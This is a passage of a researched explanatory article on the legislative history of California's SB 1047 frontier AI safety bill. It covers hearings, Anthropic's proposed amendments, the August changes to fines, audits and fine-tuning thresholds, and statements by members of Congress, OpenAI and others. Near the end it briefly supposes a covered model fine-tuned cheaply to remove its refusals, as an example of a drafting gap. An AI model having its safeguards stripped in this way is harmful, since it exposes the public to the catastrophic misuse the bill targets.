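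The two also disagreed about perjury. Bennett said developers would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, that their models would not lead to certain outcomes. The June text required an executive to certify compliance with the bill, which is a narrower claim. Wiener said perjury meant deliberately lying, as on a tax return, and called talk of developers going to prison a "scare tactic".

As in June, he mainly argued that developers already faced much broader liability. If someone used a model to burn down a building, the victims could sue both the arsonist and the developer, however small the model was. California's negligence law, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had described in April, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

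This comparison leaves out a difference in what has to be proved. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the developer's carelessness helped cause an injury, and the developer can blame the arsonist. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have won a fine by showing only that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules. The bill was narrower than existing law in who could sue and which models it covered, but it allowed the state to act earlier.

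The bill might also have helped victims in their own lawsuits, though they could not have sued under SB 1047 itself. California courts can presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law and caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent, so victims could have pointed to a skipped test as evidence of negligence. Joe Patterson, a Republican, asked why the Attorney General needed a new power if victims could already sue. Wiener answered that the bill set out a specific responsibility to test models, which he hoped would prevent both the harm and the resulting lawsuits.

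### Whether to wait

The other opposing witness was Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of the software company Databricks. His laboratory had developed Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks AI models by having people compare their answers. He said that three of the six top-ranked open-source models on the site were Chinese. He predicted that if SB 1047 passed, Californians would stop building open models and everyone would be using foreign ones within a year.

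Because SB 1047 was vetoed, nobody can test that prediction. But DeepSeek released V3, an open model, after the veto, so Chinese developers did not need the bill to become strong competitors.

Damon Connolly, a Democrat, asked the opponents whether the public should rely on companies' voluntary promises to prevent catastrophes, and whether they had signed such promises themselves. Neither witness answered the second question. Stoica said the bill dealt with hypothetical risks using hypothetical tests. He wanted the state to fund an institute that would study models and publish benchmarks, because competition and bad publicity would push companies to do well on them. He said the state could require testing if companies still failed to do it, and compared this to cars, which he said nobody regulated in 1900.

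Connolly asked, "Do we wait for a catastrophe before regulating for safety?" Wiener said that a huge number of people had died by the time the government regulated car safety in the 1960s. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, doubted that voluntary promises would last. He said Meta and Microsoft had disbanded teams responsible for AI safety or ethics, and that safety researchers had been leaving OpenAI.

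Stoica's institute would have addressed a real weakness in the bill, which relied on tests that were still immature. However, public rankings reward companies for doing well on a published test and give them less reason to look for a danger that would delay a product. The state could also have funded better tests through the institute while requiring developers to use the existing ones.

Stoica also objected that the bill tried to make models safe by limiting their cost and computing power. The bill set no limit on either, and developers could train models of any size if they met the safety duties, although those that wanted to avoid the duties had a reason to stay below the threshold.

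The committee's chair, Ash Kalra, a Democrat from San Jose, asked about liability for open-source models. Wiener pointed to the June change to the shutdown duty and said that a victim could already sue an open-source developer.

### Patterson's doubts and the vote

Patterson had not voted on the bill in the Privacy Committee two weeks earlier. Since then, he said, people from all over the world had contacted him about it by email, text and Facebook. He supported testing the models, but worried that the penalties were too heavy for a kind of testing that was still new, and that they might drive investment out of California. He asked whether the state could begin with testing and reporting.

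Wiener repeated his June claim that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its duties and a catastrophe had followed. This was still wrong about fines. In his opening statement, he had said more accurately that the Attorney General could sue a developer that skipped its safety evaluation or broke another of the bill's rules.

He also argued that the Attorney General "does not have the capacity to run around suing everyone". That may have reassured developers who were worried about trivial lawsuits, but if the Attorney General rarely sued, a careless company might decide that breaking the rules was worth the risk. Its customers and other developers could not sue it under the bill.

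Patterson said that neither supporters nor opponents had described the bill to him as "light touch", Wiener's usual phrase for it. He asked what Governor Newsom thought of the bill. "I speak for Scott Wiener, not Gavin Newsom," Wiener said. He invited the governor's comments, since the legislature had not overridden a veto in almost half a century.

Kalra said the bill struck the right balance between safety and innovation, and praised a six-page letter in which Wiener had answered his critics. So many members were at other hearings that Kalra seconded the motion himself, then held the roll open for them.

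LegiScan gives the result as nine ayes, one no and two members absent or not voting, without names. The Judiciary Committee's agenda lists these 12 members:

- **Democrats:** Ash Kalra, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, Isaac Bryan, Damon Connolly, Matt Haney, Brian Maienschein, Tina McKinnor, Blanca Pacheco and Eloise Gómez Reyes
- **Republicans:** Diane Dixon, Joe Patterson and Kate Sanchez

The totals are consistent with all nine Democrats voting yes and one Republican voting no. Patterson's questions make it plausible that he cast the no vote, but he had also praised the idea of testing, and either of the other two Republicans could have cast it.

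### Enforcement in the July 3 text

Wiener told the committee that the amendments restructured the enforcement section, strengthened whistleblower protections and made technical changes from the Privacy Committee's work. The restructuring seems to have changed the wording of the Attorney General's powers more than their substance. The state could still seek a fine before any harm occurred. Anthropic criticized this power in a letter later that month, and Wiener restricted it in August.

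The text apparently kept the rule against using subsidiaries to avoid liability. The enrolled bill voided contract terms that a developer might use to escape liability, such as terms of service that made customers pay its fines under the law. This clause probably came from the July restructuring, because the Privacy Committee's staff did not mention it in June. It would have mattered most to small businesses, which usually have to accept a large AI company's standard terms.

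| Subject | June 20 text | July 3 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue under the bill | The Attorney General | The Attorney General |
| Fines | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, then up to 30%, even without harm | Apparently the same |
| Orders to shut down or delete a model | Only after harm or to deal with an imminent threat | Apparently the same |
| Subsidiaries set up to avoid liability | A court can hold affiliated companies liable | Apparently the same |
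| Contracts that shift liability to customers | Not in the staff's summary | Probably void |
| Who must not silence whistleblowers | The developer | Probably the developer's contractors and subcontractors too |
| What an employee may report | Violations by the developer | Also any AI model capable of causing critical harm |
| Who receives the report | The Attorney General | The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner |

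### Whistleblowers

The last two changes in the table addressed a gap in existing law. The Markup (2024) explained that California mainly protected whistleblowers who reported violations of state law. An employee might believe a model was dangerous even though the company had broken no law. Under the July text, the employee could report that danger to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, the state official who handles complaints about retaliation at work.

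The Markup used the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who did not trust the company to follow its own procedures. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to raise concerns.

The new protection applied to reports about any AI model capable of causing critical harm, even one too small to fall under the bill's other duties. This partly answered the industry's argument that size is a poor measure of danger. The final bill was narrower. According to the digest on BillSponsor, it protected reports that a developer had broken the rules or that a *covered* model posed an unreasonable risk.

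An AI developer's safety protocol might say that outside experts tried and failed to remove the model's safeguards. An engineer working on the project for a testing firm the developer hired might have good reason to believe that nobody ran the tests.

Under the June 20 text, she could have told the Attorney General, because a false protocol would probably have violated the bill. But the bill barred only the developer from blocking or punishing an employee's report, and it was doubtful that she counted as the developer's employee, since she worked for the testing firm. If her firm fired her to keep its client, she would have had to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law would probably have protected her from her own employer, since it covers reports to a government agency about violations of state law. It would have helped her less if the developer had asked the firm to take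 her off the project.

Under the July 3 text, she could also have gone to the Labor Commissioner. The enrolled bill forbids the developer, contractors and subcontractors to silence or punish an employee for making such a report. It also lets employees of contractors and subcontractors use the developer's anonymous complaint process, and lets a worker who suffers retaliation ask a court for a temporary order to stop it. These clauses were probably already in the July text, and if so, the firm could not lawfully have fired her for the report. Under either version, she needed only reasonable cause to believe that her information showed a violation, not proof that the protocol was false.

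If an employee discovered that the model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, even though the protocol was accurate and the developer had followed it, the June version would have protected her only if she reasonably believed that the developer was breaking the bill's rules. Under the July version, the danger itself was enough. Neither version protected her if she went to a newspaper instead of the state.

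### What Wiener had promised the Privacy Committee

The July amendments dealt with enforcement and whistleblowers, two of the subjects on which Wiener had promised the Privacy Committee further work. The technical changes may also have brought some of the bill's terms closer to the industry's. When Wiener listed the amendments, he did not mention the structure of the Board of Frontier Models, the exemption for harms from information, or moving CalCompute to the university system.

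Wiener did not mention the audit date either. The June text required outside audits starting in 2028 and had the Department of Technology hire consultants to create CalCompute. The final bill moved the start of audits to 2026 and assigned the planning of CalCompute to a consortium within the Government Operations Agency. The audit date therefore most likely changed in August. The plan for CalCompute probably did too, though Wiener may have counted it among the technical changes in July.

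## Assembly Appropriations and the August amendments

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 with amendments on August 15, 2024, by 11 votes to 3. The amended text, published on August 19, dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and the bill's criminal penalties. It also limited the Attorney General's power to fine developers to violations that had caused harm or created an imminent threat. Several of these changes matched requests that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had made in a letter three weeks earlier.

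### What the July text would have cost

The committee's job was to consider what the bill would cost the state, and its staff issued an analysis on August 5. The July 3 text kept most of the June rewrite by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, including the Division, which had a lot of work to do. It would:

- review developers' yearly certificates and publish summaries
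- write guidance on safety and on audits
- publish anonymized reports of safety incidents
- advise the Attorney General on possible violations
- propose instructions for juries
- update the computing thresholds every year
- appoint two advisory committees, one on AI emergencies and one on open-source models

A 20-person office would cost $4 million a year, at a guess of $200,000 per person for pay and overhead. The July text let the Division recover its costs through fees on developers. If four companies had covered models, each would pay $1 million a year, or 1% of the $100 million that computing power for the smallest covered model would cost. But the fees would not pay for the Attorney General's lawsuits.

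Because the perjury clause expanded the scope of a crime, the official digest described the bill as creating a "state-mandated local program", meaning that local governments might have extra costs.

On August 7 the committee put SB 1047 on the suspense file, where costly bills wait for a single later decision. It had 295 bills to consider that morning, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2024). For suspense-file bills, authors could waive their presentations, and members of the public could give only their name, organization and position. CalMatters lists no hearings between July 2 and August 28 at which members discussed SB 1047.

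### Anthropic's July letter

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, the Democrat who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee and had voted for the bill in the Privacy Committee in June. Anthropic said it did not support the bill as it stood but would if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic wanted. It left open whether it would support the bill with only some of those changes.

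Anthropic agreed with Wiener about the danger. It thought AI models would very likely be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and that companies did not have enough incentive to prevent it. It also supported requiring a safety and security protocol, which resembled its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It had used that policy for two major product launches and found the burden reasonable for a company that could afford to train a covered model.

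Anthropic objected mainly to the state judging the quality of a company's safety protocol before anything had gone wrong. Its leaders had spent months writing their own policy, and found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. In its letter, the company called such policies "wet clay" and warned that enforcing detailed standards so early might force companies to keep using methods that turned out to be poor.

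Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Each company would decide what its protocol contained and publish it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company had no protocol, did not follow it, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a defect in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

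The California Chamber of Commerce had compared developers to engine makers, who are not to blame for every crash. Anthropic used a similar comparison to argue that developers do have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. If a terrorist plans an attack on a laptop, a court will not blame the manufacturer, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help. Anthropic's answer to the Chamber was better than the one Wiener had given in July, because Anthropic explained why AI differs from other general-purpose tools.

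A well-known weakness of deterrence is that a company cannot pay more than it has. If a developer worth $1 billion caused a disaster, its owners would lose about $1 billion whether the damage was $2 billion or $20 billion, so they have too little reason to spend money on preventing the larger disaster. Anthropic wrote that skeptics could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "at their own peril", but other people would also be in peril if the skeptics were wrong.

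### The decision of August 15

Wicks opened the suspense hearing by warning about the state's tight budget, then went through 315 bills. She spoke two sentences about SB 1047, according to the CalMatters transcript, and nobody else discussed it. She announced that the bill would pass with author's amendments, which changed its reporting and auditing requirements and narrowed the plan for CalCompute. She then said it was out "on a B roll call".

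Wicks used labels such as "B roll call" for standard patterns of votes, so the clerk did not have to call every name on every bill. The official history gives only the totals for SB 1047, but Open States' *Vote on SB 1170* (2024) lists the names for a mental health bill that passed on a B roll call that day, also by 11 to 3. On that bill, all 11 Democrats voted yes, Republicans Diane Dixon, Kate Sanchez and Tri Ta voted no, and a fourth Republican, Jim Patterson, did not vote. The votes on SB 1047 were very probably the same.

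Wicks did not mention the changes concerning perjury, the legal standard, the Attorney General's powers or fine-tuning. Wiener's office announced those changes in a press release the same day. Wicks said the text of most amendments would be available to the public on Monday, August 19, four days after the committee voted.

At the same hearing, the committee stopped SB 893, a bill to create a state AI research hub. The smaller plan for CalCompute may have helped SB 1047 avoid the same result.

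### What Anthropic got

The table lists Anthropic's requests and their outcomes. The outcomes of the largest requests come from Wiener's press release. The rest come from the final bill, so a few of those changes may date from the Assembly's further amendments on August 22.

| Request | Anthropic's reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies decide what their protocols contain | Nobody knows the best practices yet | Refused |
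| Before any harm, let the state act only over missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | The state may be wrong about which precautions work | Partly accepted: fines require harm or an imminent threat, but the state still sets standards |
| After a catastrophe, count the quality of the protocol in judging whether the developer took reasonable care | Companies would have a reason to write good protocols | Accepted |
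| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | It would have broad, vague powers and no experience of building models | Accepted |
| Let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds for covered models | The law should narrow as people learn more about the risks | Partly accepted: the agency can update the definition, and not only to narrow it |
| Delete the rules on uniform prices | They have nothing to do with catastrophes and may distort markets | Probably accepted |
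| Delete the know-your-customer rule | It duplicates federal requirements | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Broader protection could lead to leaks of trade secrets | Refused |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | The rules would reach thousands of firms, even food vendors | Refused |
| Ask for less exact and repeatable test plans before training | Training takes months, and the tests change | Partly accepted: the detailed record seems to come with the later tests |
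| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer has assessed it | The text could be read as forbidding such tests | Accepted |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | The bill can work without them | Accepted |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations, and delete the catch-all for other grave harms | Defense is a federal matter, and the catch-all is vague | Mostly refused |
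| Have developers publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the Division | The Division would no longer exist | Partly accepted: the Attorney General can see the full version |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | The threshold would be predictable and spare smaller companies | Partly accepted: $10 million, without the 10% |
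| Instead of deleting a dangerous model, keep a few copies under high security | Deletion destroys a costly asset for good | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident, not 72 hours | A short deadline distracts people who are handling the incident | Refused |

By this count, Wiener accepted five requests, partly accepted five and refused seven. But he gave way on more of the important ones, since the Division and the fines had been central to how the state would enforce the bill.

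One of Anthropic's reasons, that the bill duplicated a federal know-your-customer rule, was weak because the rule was still only a proposal and, unlike SB 1047, left out American customers.

### The Division and the board

Wiener's press release said that removing the Division would not significantly reduce the state's ability to hold bad actors accountable, because the Attorney General had always been responsible for enforcing the bill. The Government Operations Agency, an existing department, would take over some of the Division's work, including the yearly regulations on which models the bill covered. Developers would send their safety incident reports and statements of compliance to the Attorney General.

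The amendments kept the Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine. According to BillSponsor's digest, the board would have to approve the agency's regulations before they took effect. It would therefore check the work of an agency it did not run, rather than supervise an office.

Abolishing the Division saved money, but it also removed the fees on developers that would have paid for it. Taxpayers would presumably cover whatever the agency and the board cost.

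The larger loss was expertise. Under the July text, the Division's staff would have read the technical documents and told the Attorney General about possible violations. The August text instead sent those documents directly to the Attorney General's lawyers. If a developer reported the theft of part of a model's weights, the lawyers would need technical help to judge how serious it was. The state could hire consultants, but it would have no office that followed the field all year. However, Assembly member Jacqui Irwin had doubted in June that the state could recruit enough experts for the Division.

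### Perjury and false statements

The July text required a senior executive to sign a certificate every year and the developer to file another within 30 days of first releasing a model, both under penalty of perjury. The August text replaced these certificates with statements of compliance that carried no criminal penalty.

Wiener's office said opponents had misrepresented the perjury clause, and that civil penalties would be enough to deter lying to the government. The clause had frightened people, but it applied only to deliberate lies, so Wiener lost little by giving it up.

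The change fit awkwardly with the new limit on fines. The main fine in the final bill applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, so an executive's false statement that outside experts had tested a model might not have led to a fine under SB 1047 if the model did no harm. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the company to comply, or sued under California's general laws against deceptive business practices.

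Anthropic had asked for more than this. Its proposal would have let the state penalize materially false statements before any harm occurred, because the approach depended on companies being honest about their protocols.

### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

The July text required a safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that a developer who followed it would not produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to name tests and results that would be enough to give this assurance.

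The August text required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model. This is the ordinary standard in negligence law, based on what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. Replacing "assurance" with "care" shifted the test from what the evidence showed about the model to how the developer behaved.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help someone make a dangerous virus. It runs the best tests available, hires biologists to try to get around the safeguards, and finds nothing alarming. But scientists agree that these tests still miss some dangerous abilities.

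Under the July standard, a court would ask whether a company's test results justified confidence that its model did not pose an unreasonable risk. If the tests were too crude to justify that confidence, the company would have failed the standard, even though no better test was available. Under the August standard, the court would ask whether the company had tested as a careful developer would. It probably had, so it would have met the standard despite the remaining doubt.

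The new standard could be harder to meet in some cases. A company might have skipped a cheap test that all its competitors ran but had other good evidence that its model was safe. It could have claimed reasonable assurance under the old standard, but a court applying the new one might still have found it careless.

Judges and economists sometimes define carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by the amount the precaution would have reduced its probability. If a $2 million test would cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by one percentage point, the test is worth $10 million and a careful developer would run it. If it would cut the chance by only a tenth of a point, it is worth $1 million and the developer could reasonably skip it. Nobody could estimate these probabilities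 well in 2024, so in practice a court would have relied more on what other developers did.

Wiener's office said the bill would list some factors for courts to consider, such as whether a developer had consulted NIST's standards and how its safety plan compared with other companies' plans. The July text had included the quality of the safety plan only in jury instructions that the Division would propose and the courts could reject.

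Comparing companies has a drawback when there are so few of them. If every frontier developer skipped a test, each could cite the others as evidence that skipping it was normal. Courts can find a whole industry careless, but they do not often do so.

The change kept the ban on releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The company in the virus example would have met its duty of care in testing, but it still could not have released the model if the remaining doubt was serious enough.

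### Fines before harm

Under the July text, a company that spent $200 million on computing power and skipped its safety tests could have faced a $20 million fine even if nothing had gone wrong. The August text allowed such a fine only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage, or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

The Attorney General could still go to court before any harm occurred. Under the July text, judges could order a model changed or shut down only after harm or in response to an imminent threat. The final bill seems to have dropped that condition for court orders and added it to fines. If so, before any harm or imminent threat, the state could have asked a judge to make a company run its tests but could not have fined it for skipping them.

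This was a substantial concession, because a company that expects nothing worse than an order to comply has some reason to wait until someone notices a violation. The Attorney General might not find out until an employee or an auditor reported it.

There was also an argument for this concession. Anthropic feared that officials would punish companies for choosing the wrong tests when nobody yet knew the right ones, and a court order to correct a bad protocol costs an honest company much less than a $20 million fine. But that fear hardly applies to a company that ran no tests. Wiener gave up more on this point than Anthropic had asked, because Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against a developer that failed to follow its own protocol.

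### The $10 million condition

The July text set a fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, regardless of cost. The August text kept that number and added that the computing power had to cost more than $10 million at market prices. The AGORA copy of the later text includes the same cost condition in the clause that applies from 2027.

Suppose a company fine-tunes a covered model with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, and the computing power costs $8 million:

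| | July 3 text | August 19 text |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations? | Yes | Yes |
| More than $10 million? | Not required | No |
| New covered model? | Yes | No |

The July text would have required this company to have its own safety protocol, run tests and, from 2028, undergo audits. The August amendments would have freed it from all of a developer's duties and left the original developer responsible for taking reasonable care over what others did with its model.

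No company could have done this for $8 million in 2024. At about $2 an hour for a leading chip, the job would have cost roughly $56 million, and both texts would have covered the result. The price would have to fall to about 29 cents an hour to bring the total down to $8 million.

At 2024 prices, the cost condition made no difference, because even the smallest fine-tuning job that reached 3 × 10²⁵ operations cost about $42 million. The condition would have mattered only if the price of computing fell below 48 cents an hour.

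Wiener's office presented the $10 million figure as protection for startups that fine-tune open-source models. The July text already exempted nearly all of them through its threshold for computing operations, but it also let the Division lower that threshold starting in 2027, which could have made even a small business count as a developer. The August text prevented this by letting the agency change the operations threshold but not the $10 million cost condition.

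Anthropic's version would have protected larger companies as well. For a model that cost $500 million to train, Anthropic's 10% rule would have set the threshold at $50 million. The August text kept it at $10 million, so responsibility passed to the company doing the fine-tuning at a lower level of spending.

### Audits and CalCompute

Not all the amendments favored developers. The June text required an auditor's certificate from 2028, and on July 3 the legislature replaced it with a yearly independent audit starting the same year. The August amendments evidently moved the start of the audits to January 1, 2026, since Wicks listed auditing among the changes and the final bill has that date.

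Anthropic had not asked for any change to audits, and Wiener's reasons for moving the date are not on record. But without the Division, the state needed another way to check on developers, and audits cost it very little because developers pay for them. An auditor could also discover a false statement or a skipped test before anyone was hurt, which partly made up for the loss of the fines. Only a few firms could have audited a frontier model in 2024, however, and they would now have had less than a year and a half to prepare.

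The amendments also reduced CalCompute from a computing cluster to a plan for one, which would cost far less than building the cluster. Under the final bill, a consortium would design a framework and report to the legislature by January 1, 2026, but only if a later budget funded the work.

### Compromise or retreat

Wiener called the changes he had accepted "very reasonable". He said they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, and built on the changes he had already made for open-source developers. On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between its own proposal and the original bill. That description matches the table fairly well, though each side had an interest in calling the result balanced.

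Several reporters emphasized what Wiener had given up. Zeff (2024) wrote in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* that the state would have less power to hold AI labs to account. WebJosh's *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* described the amendments as concessions to critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google. Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test* said the changes were meant to calm the industry.

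The August amendments weakened the bill by removing most of its provisions for punishing developers before a disaster, which had set SB 1047 apart from ordinary injury law. But developers still had to write protocols, test their models and keep dangerous ones private, and they would face outside audits two years sooner.

Other critics thought the amendments had not gone far enough. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas on August 19, four days after sending Newsom a letter against the bill. They acknowledged that the new version was clearer and more flexible, but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Wiener could not have met this objection by changing a penalty or a threshold, because people who thought California should regulate uses of AI instead of models, or leave frontier safety to Congress, would have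 opposed any version that kept the duties on developers.

That makes it harder to assess the charge that the bill was "unworkable." The August text fixed some real defects, such as the clause that could be read as forbidding outside tests, and replaced an unfamiliar standard with one that courts apply every day. Developers still had to predict how a judge would define reasonable care in a field with almost no precedents, which was a serious difficulty but one they already faced under negligence law.

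### What happened in private

There is no public record of the negotiations between the July letter and the August vote, but Anthropic's influence is clear from the amendments. Its letter proposed the $10 million figure, the words "reasonable care" and the Government Operations Agency as the Division's replacement, and all three appeared in the bill within a month. Wiener told the Los Angeles Times that he had taken the company's concerns into account.

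Wiener's reasons for accepting some requests and not others are less clear. Abolishing the Division pleased Anthropic, saved the state money and dealt with Irwin's doubts about hiring. Any of these could have been the deciding reason. Wicks called the changes author's amendments, which suggests that Wiener had agreed to them before the hearing. But a chair can tell an author privately which changes a bill needs in order to pass, and it is not known whether Wicks or her staff insisted on any of these.

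Newsom's role is also uncertain. His spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times only that the governor would evaluate the bill on its merits if it reached him. Wiener had good reason to make the bill easier to sign, since the legislature was very unlikely to override a veto. Neither side has said whether anyone in Newsom's office told Wiener what would make the bill acceptable.

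## The final Assembly and Senate votes, August 2024

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28, 2024, by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 30 to 9. That month, nine California Democrats in Congress and OpenAI publicly opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Most of the letters stating these positions went to Governor Newsom, which suggests both sides expected the legislature to pass the bill.

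### Members of Congress

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. In an August 7 letter to Wiener, which the committee's Democrats published, she wrote that she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to move quickly. By then it had passed the Senate and two Assembly committees.

On August 15, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called the request a rare move. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, soon joined them, calling the bill "more harmful than helpful" to California's leadership in AI, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to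 oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

Politico reported that Wiener might run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat. On August 29, the day of the Senate's final vote, Pelosi told KQED that her opposition to the bill had "nothing to do with elections".

Lofgren and Eshoo also wrote to the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, on August 19, after Wiener agreed to weaken the bill. Their letter, also from the House Science Committee Democrats, was the most detailed of the congressional statements. It praised the whistleblower protections, CalCompute and the new public reporting, but still asked the legislature to reject the bill.

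Critics argued that the tests and standards a developer would need were badly underdeveloped, so the state had too little evidence to justify such a restrictive law. The objection was serious, but the bill's reasonable care standard partly answered it, because a developer would have to test only as well as a careful company could.

Lofgren and Eshoo wanted federal rules on the physical tools needed to make chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Such rules could prevent attacks with these weapons even if a dangerous model was already in circulation. But they would not prevent a cyberattack on a power grid, for which the attacker may need only a computer.

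They also wrote that Californians could download a model published in another state. The bill could not have stopped a developer that did no business in California from publishing one there.

Rivas voted for the bill nine days after they wrote to him.

### OpenAI's letter

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on August 21 to oppose the bill, and sent copies to Newsom and every member of the Assembly. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, mainly argued that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. He added that only a few people have the expertise to judge its risks, and that states would compete with federal agencies to hire them. This concern had weakened that week because Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division, the state office that would have needed most of those experts.

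Kwon also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Brice reported that Wiener called this a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians.

Wiener also said that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General's enforcement powers and the Board of Frontier Models, but objected only to a state being in charge of them. Wiener's reply did not answer that objection, which didn't depend on the bill's details, but it did show that OpenAI had not called the duties unworkable.

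Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. They dealt with the federal AI Safety Institute, access to research computing, and AI education. As he described them, none would require a developer to test a model, so they were not a substitute for SB 1047.

He also thanked Wiener's staff for their "engagement with us over the last several months". This is some evidence against the accusation that Wiener listened only to the bill's supporters, at least by the summer.

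### Anthropic and Elon Musk

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom on the same day as OpenAI, saying the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. According to Brice, Anthropic thought the main benefits were that companies would be more open with the public about safety and would have a reason to invest in reducing risk. Anthropic still worried about overly broad enforcement and reporting duties. Amodei wrote that some framework was critical, whether or not it was SB 1047.

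Anthropic expected to have to comply with the bill, so legislators now had a frontier developer's word that the burden was tolerable, though the company stopped well short of campaigning for the bill.

Musk, whose company xAI was also training large models, posted on August 26 that it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. In the part of the post that the polling site iSideWith reproduces, he wrote that he had favored regulating AI for more than 20 years, and he compared this to regulating other products that may endanger the public. He did not discuss any of the bill's provisions. His statement mattered mostly because it made it harder to describe the bill as opposed by the whole industry.

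AI researchers were divided too. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of neural networks, supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, opposed it because she thought it would hurt small developers that were already behind the large companies.

### The text of August 22

The Assembly last amended the bill on August 22. The bill's official history lists these amendments without describing them, so it is uncertain which details of the final text date from that day. The amendments were probably minor, since four days later Brice still described the removal of the perjury penalty and the Division, both from August 19, as the most recent changes.

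The legislature did not amend the bill after August 22, so members voted on the same text that was later enrolled. By then the drafters had corrected several weaknesses in the June rewrite.

The June exclusion for "otherwise publicly accessible" information could have excused a developer whose model pieced together instructions for a nerve agent from scattered papers. The final text excluded information only if an ordinary person could reasonably get it from sources other than a covered model or its derivatives. Few ordinary people could have worked out the instructions from those papers, so the developer would have had a much weaker excuse.

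For crimes a model commits on its own, the June text counted only serious or violent felonies, which left out most fraud. The final text counted any crime in the state's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if it caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Fraud requires intent, so a fraud that caused that much damage would have counted.

The final text excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to cause that harm. For example, if a criminal broke into a water system with an ordinary hacking program and used a covered model only to translate the ransom note, the model's developer would not have been responsible.

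The bill's whistleblower provisions protected an employee who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, even if the employer had broken no law. The bill's official digest describes this protection more narrowly, as applying to reports that a "covered" model is dangerous.

The governor would appoint five of the nine members of the Board of Frontier Models: one each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each on weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Assembly's speaker would appoint two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint the other two members. None could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so an OpenAI employee with shares in the company could not have taken the industry seat.

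The fines for companies that rented out computing clusters were small. A company that failed to check a customer's identity could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. A customer training a covered model would need more than $100 million of computing power, so the first fine would be less than 0.05% of the sale. The $50,000 and $100,000 limits applied only to cluster operators and auditors, and developers could be fined far more, but Brice gave these figures as the fines for AI companies in general.

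The final text also seems to contain a drafting mistake about fine-tuned models. A model fine-tuned too little to become a new covered model was supposed to remain a derivative, and the original developer would still have duties for it. But the definition of a derivative included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations *and* cost more than $10 million.

Under the bill's literal wording, a covered model that someone fine-tuned for $500 to remove its refusals was neither a new covered model nor a derivative, so some of the original developer's duties would not have applied to it. A court would probably have rejected this reading, because it makes little sense to regulate a $20 million modification and ignore a $500 one that is just as dangerous. The bill separately required a developer's tests to assess the risks of later modifications. Still, a company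 that published its model weights could have used the literal wording in its defense.

### The Assembly vote

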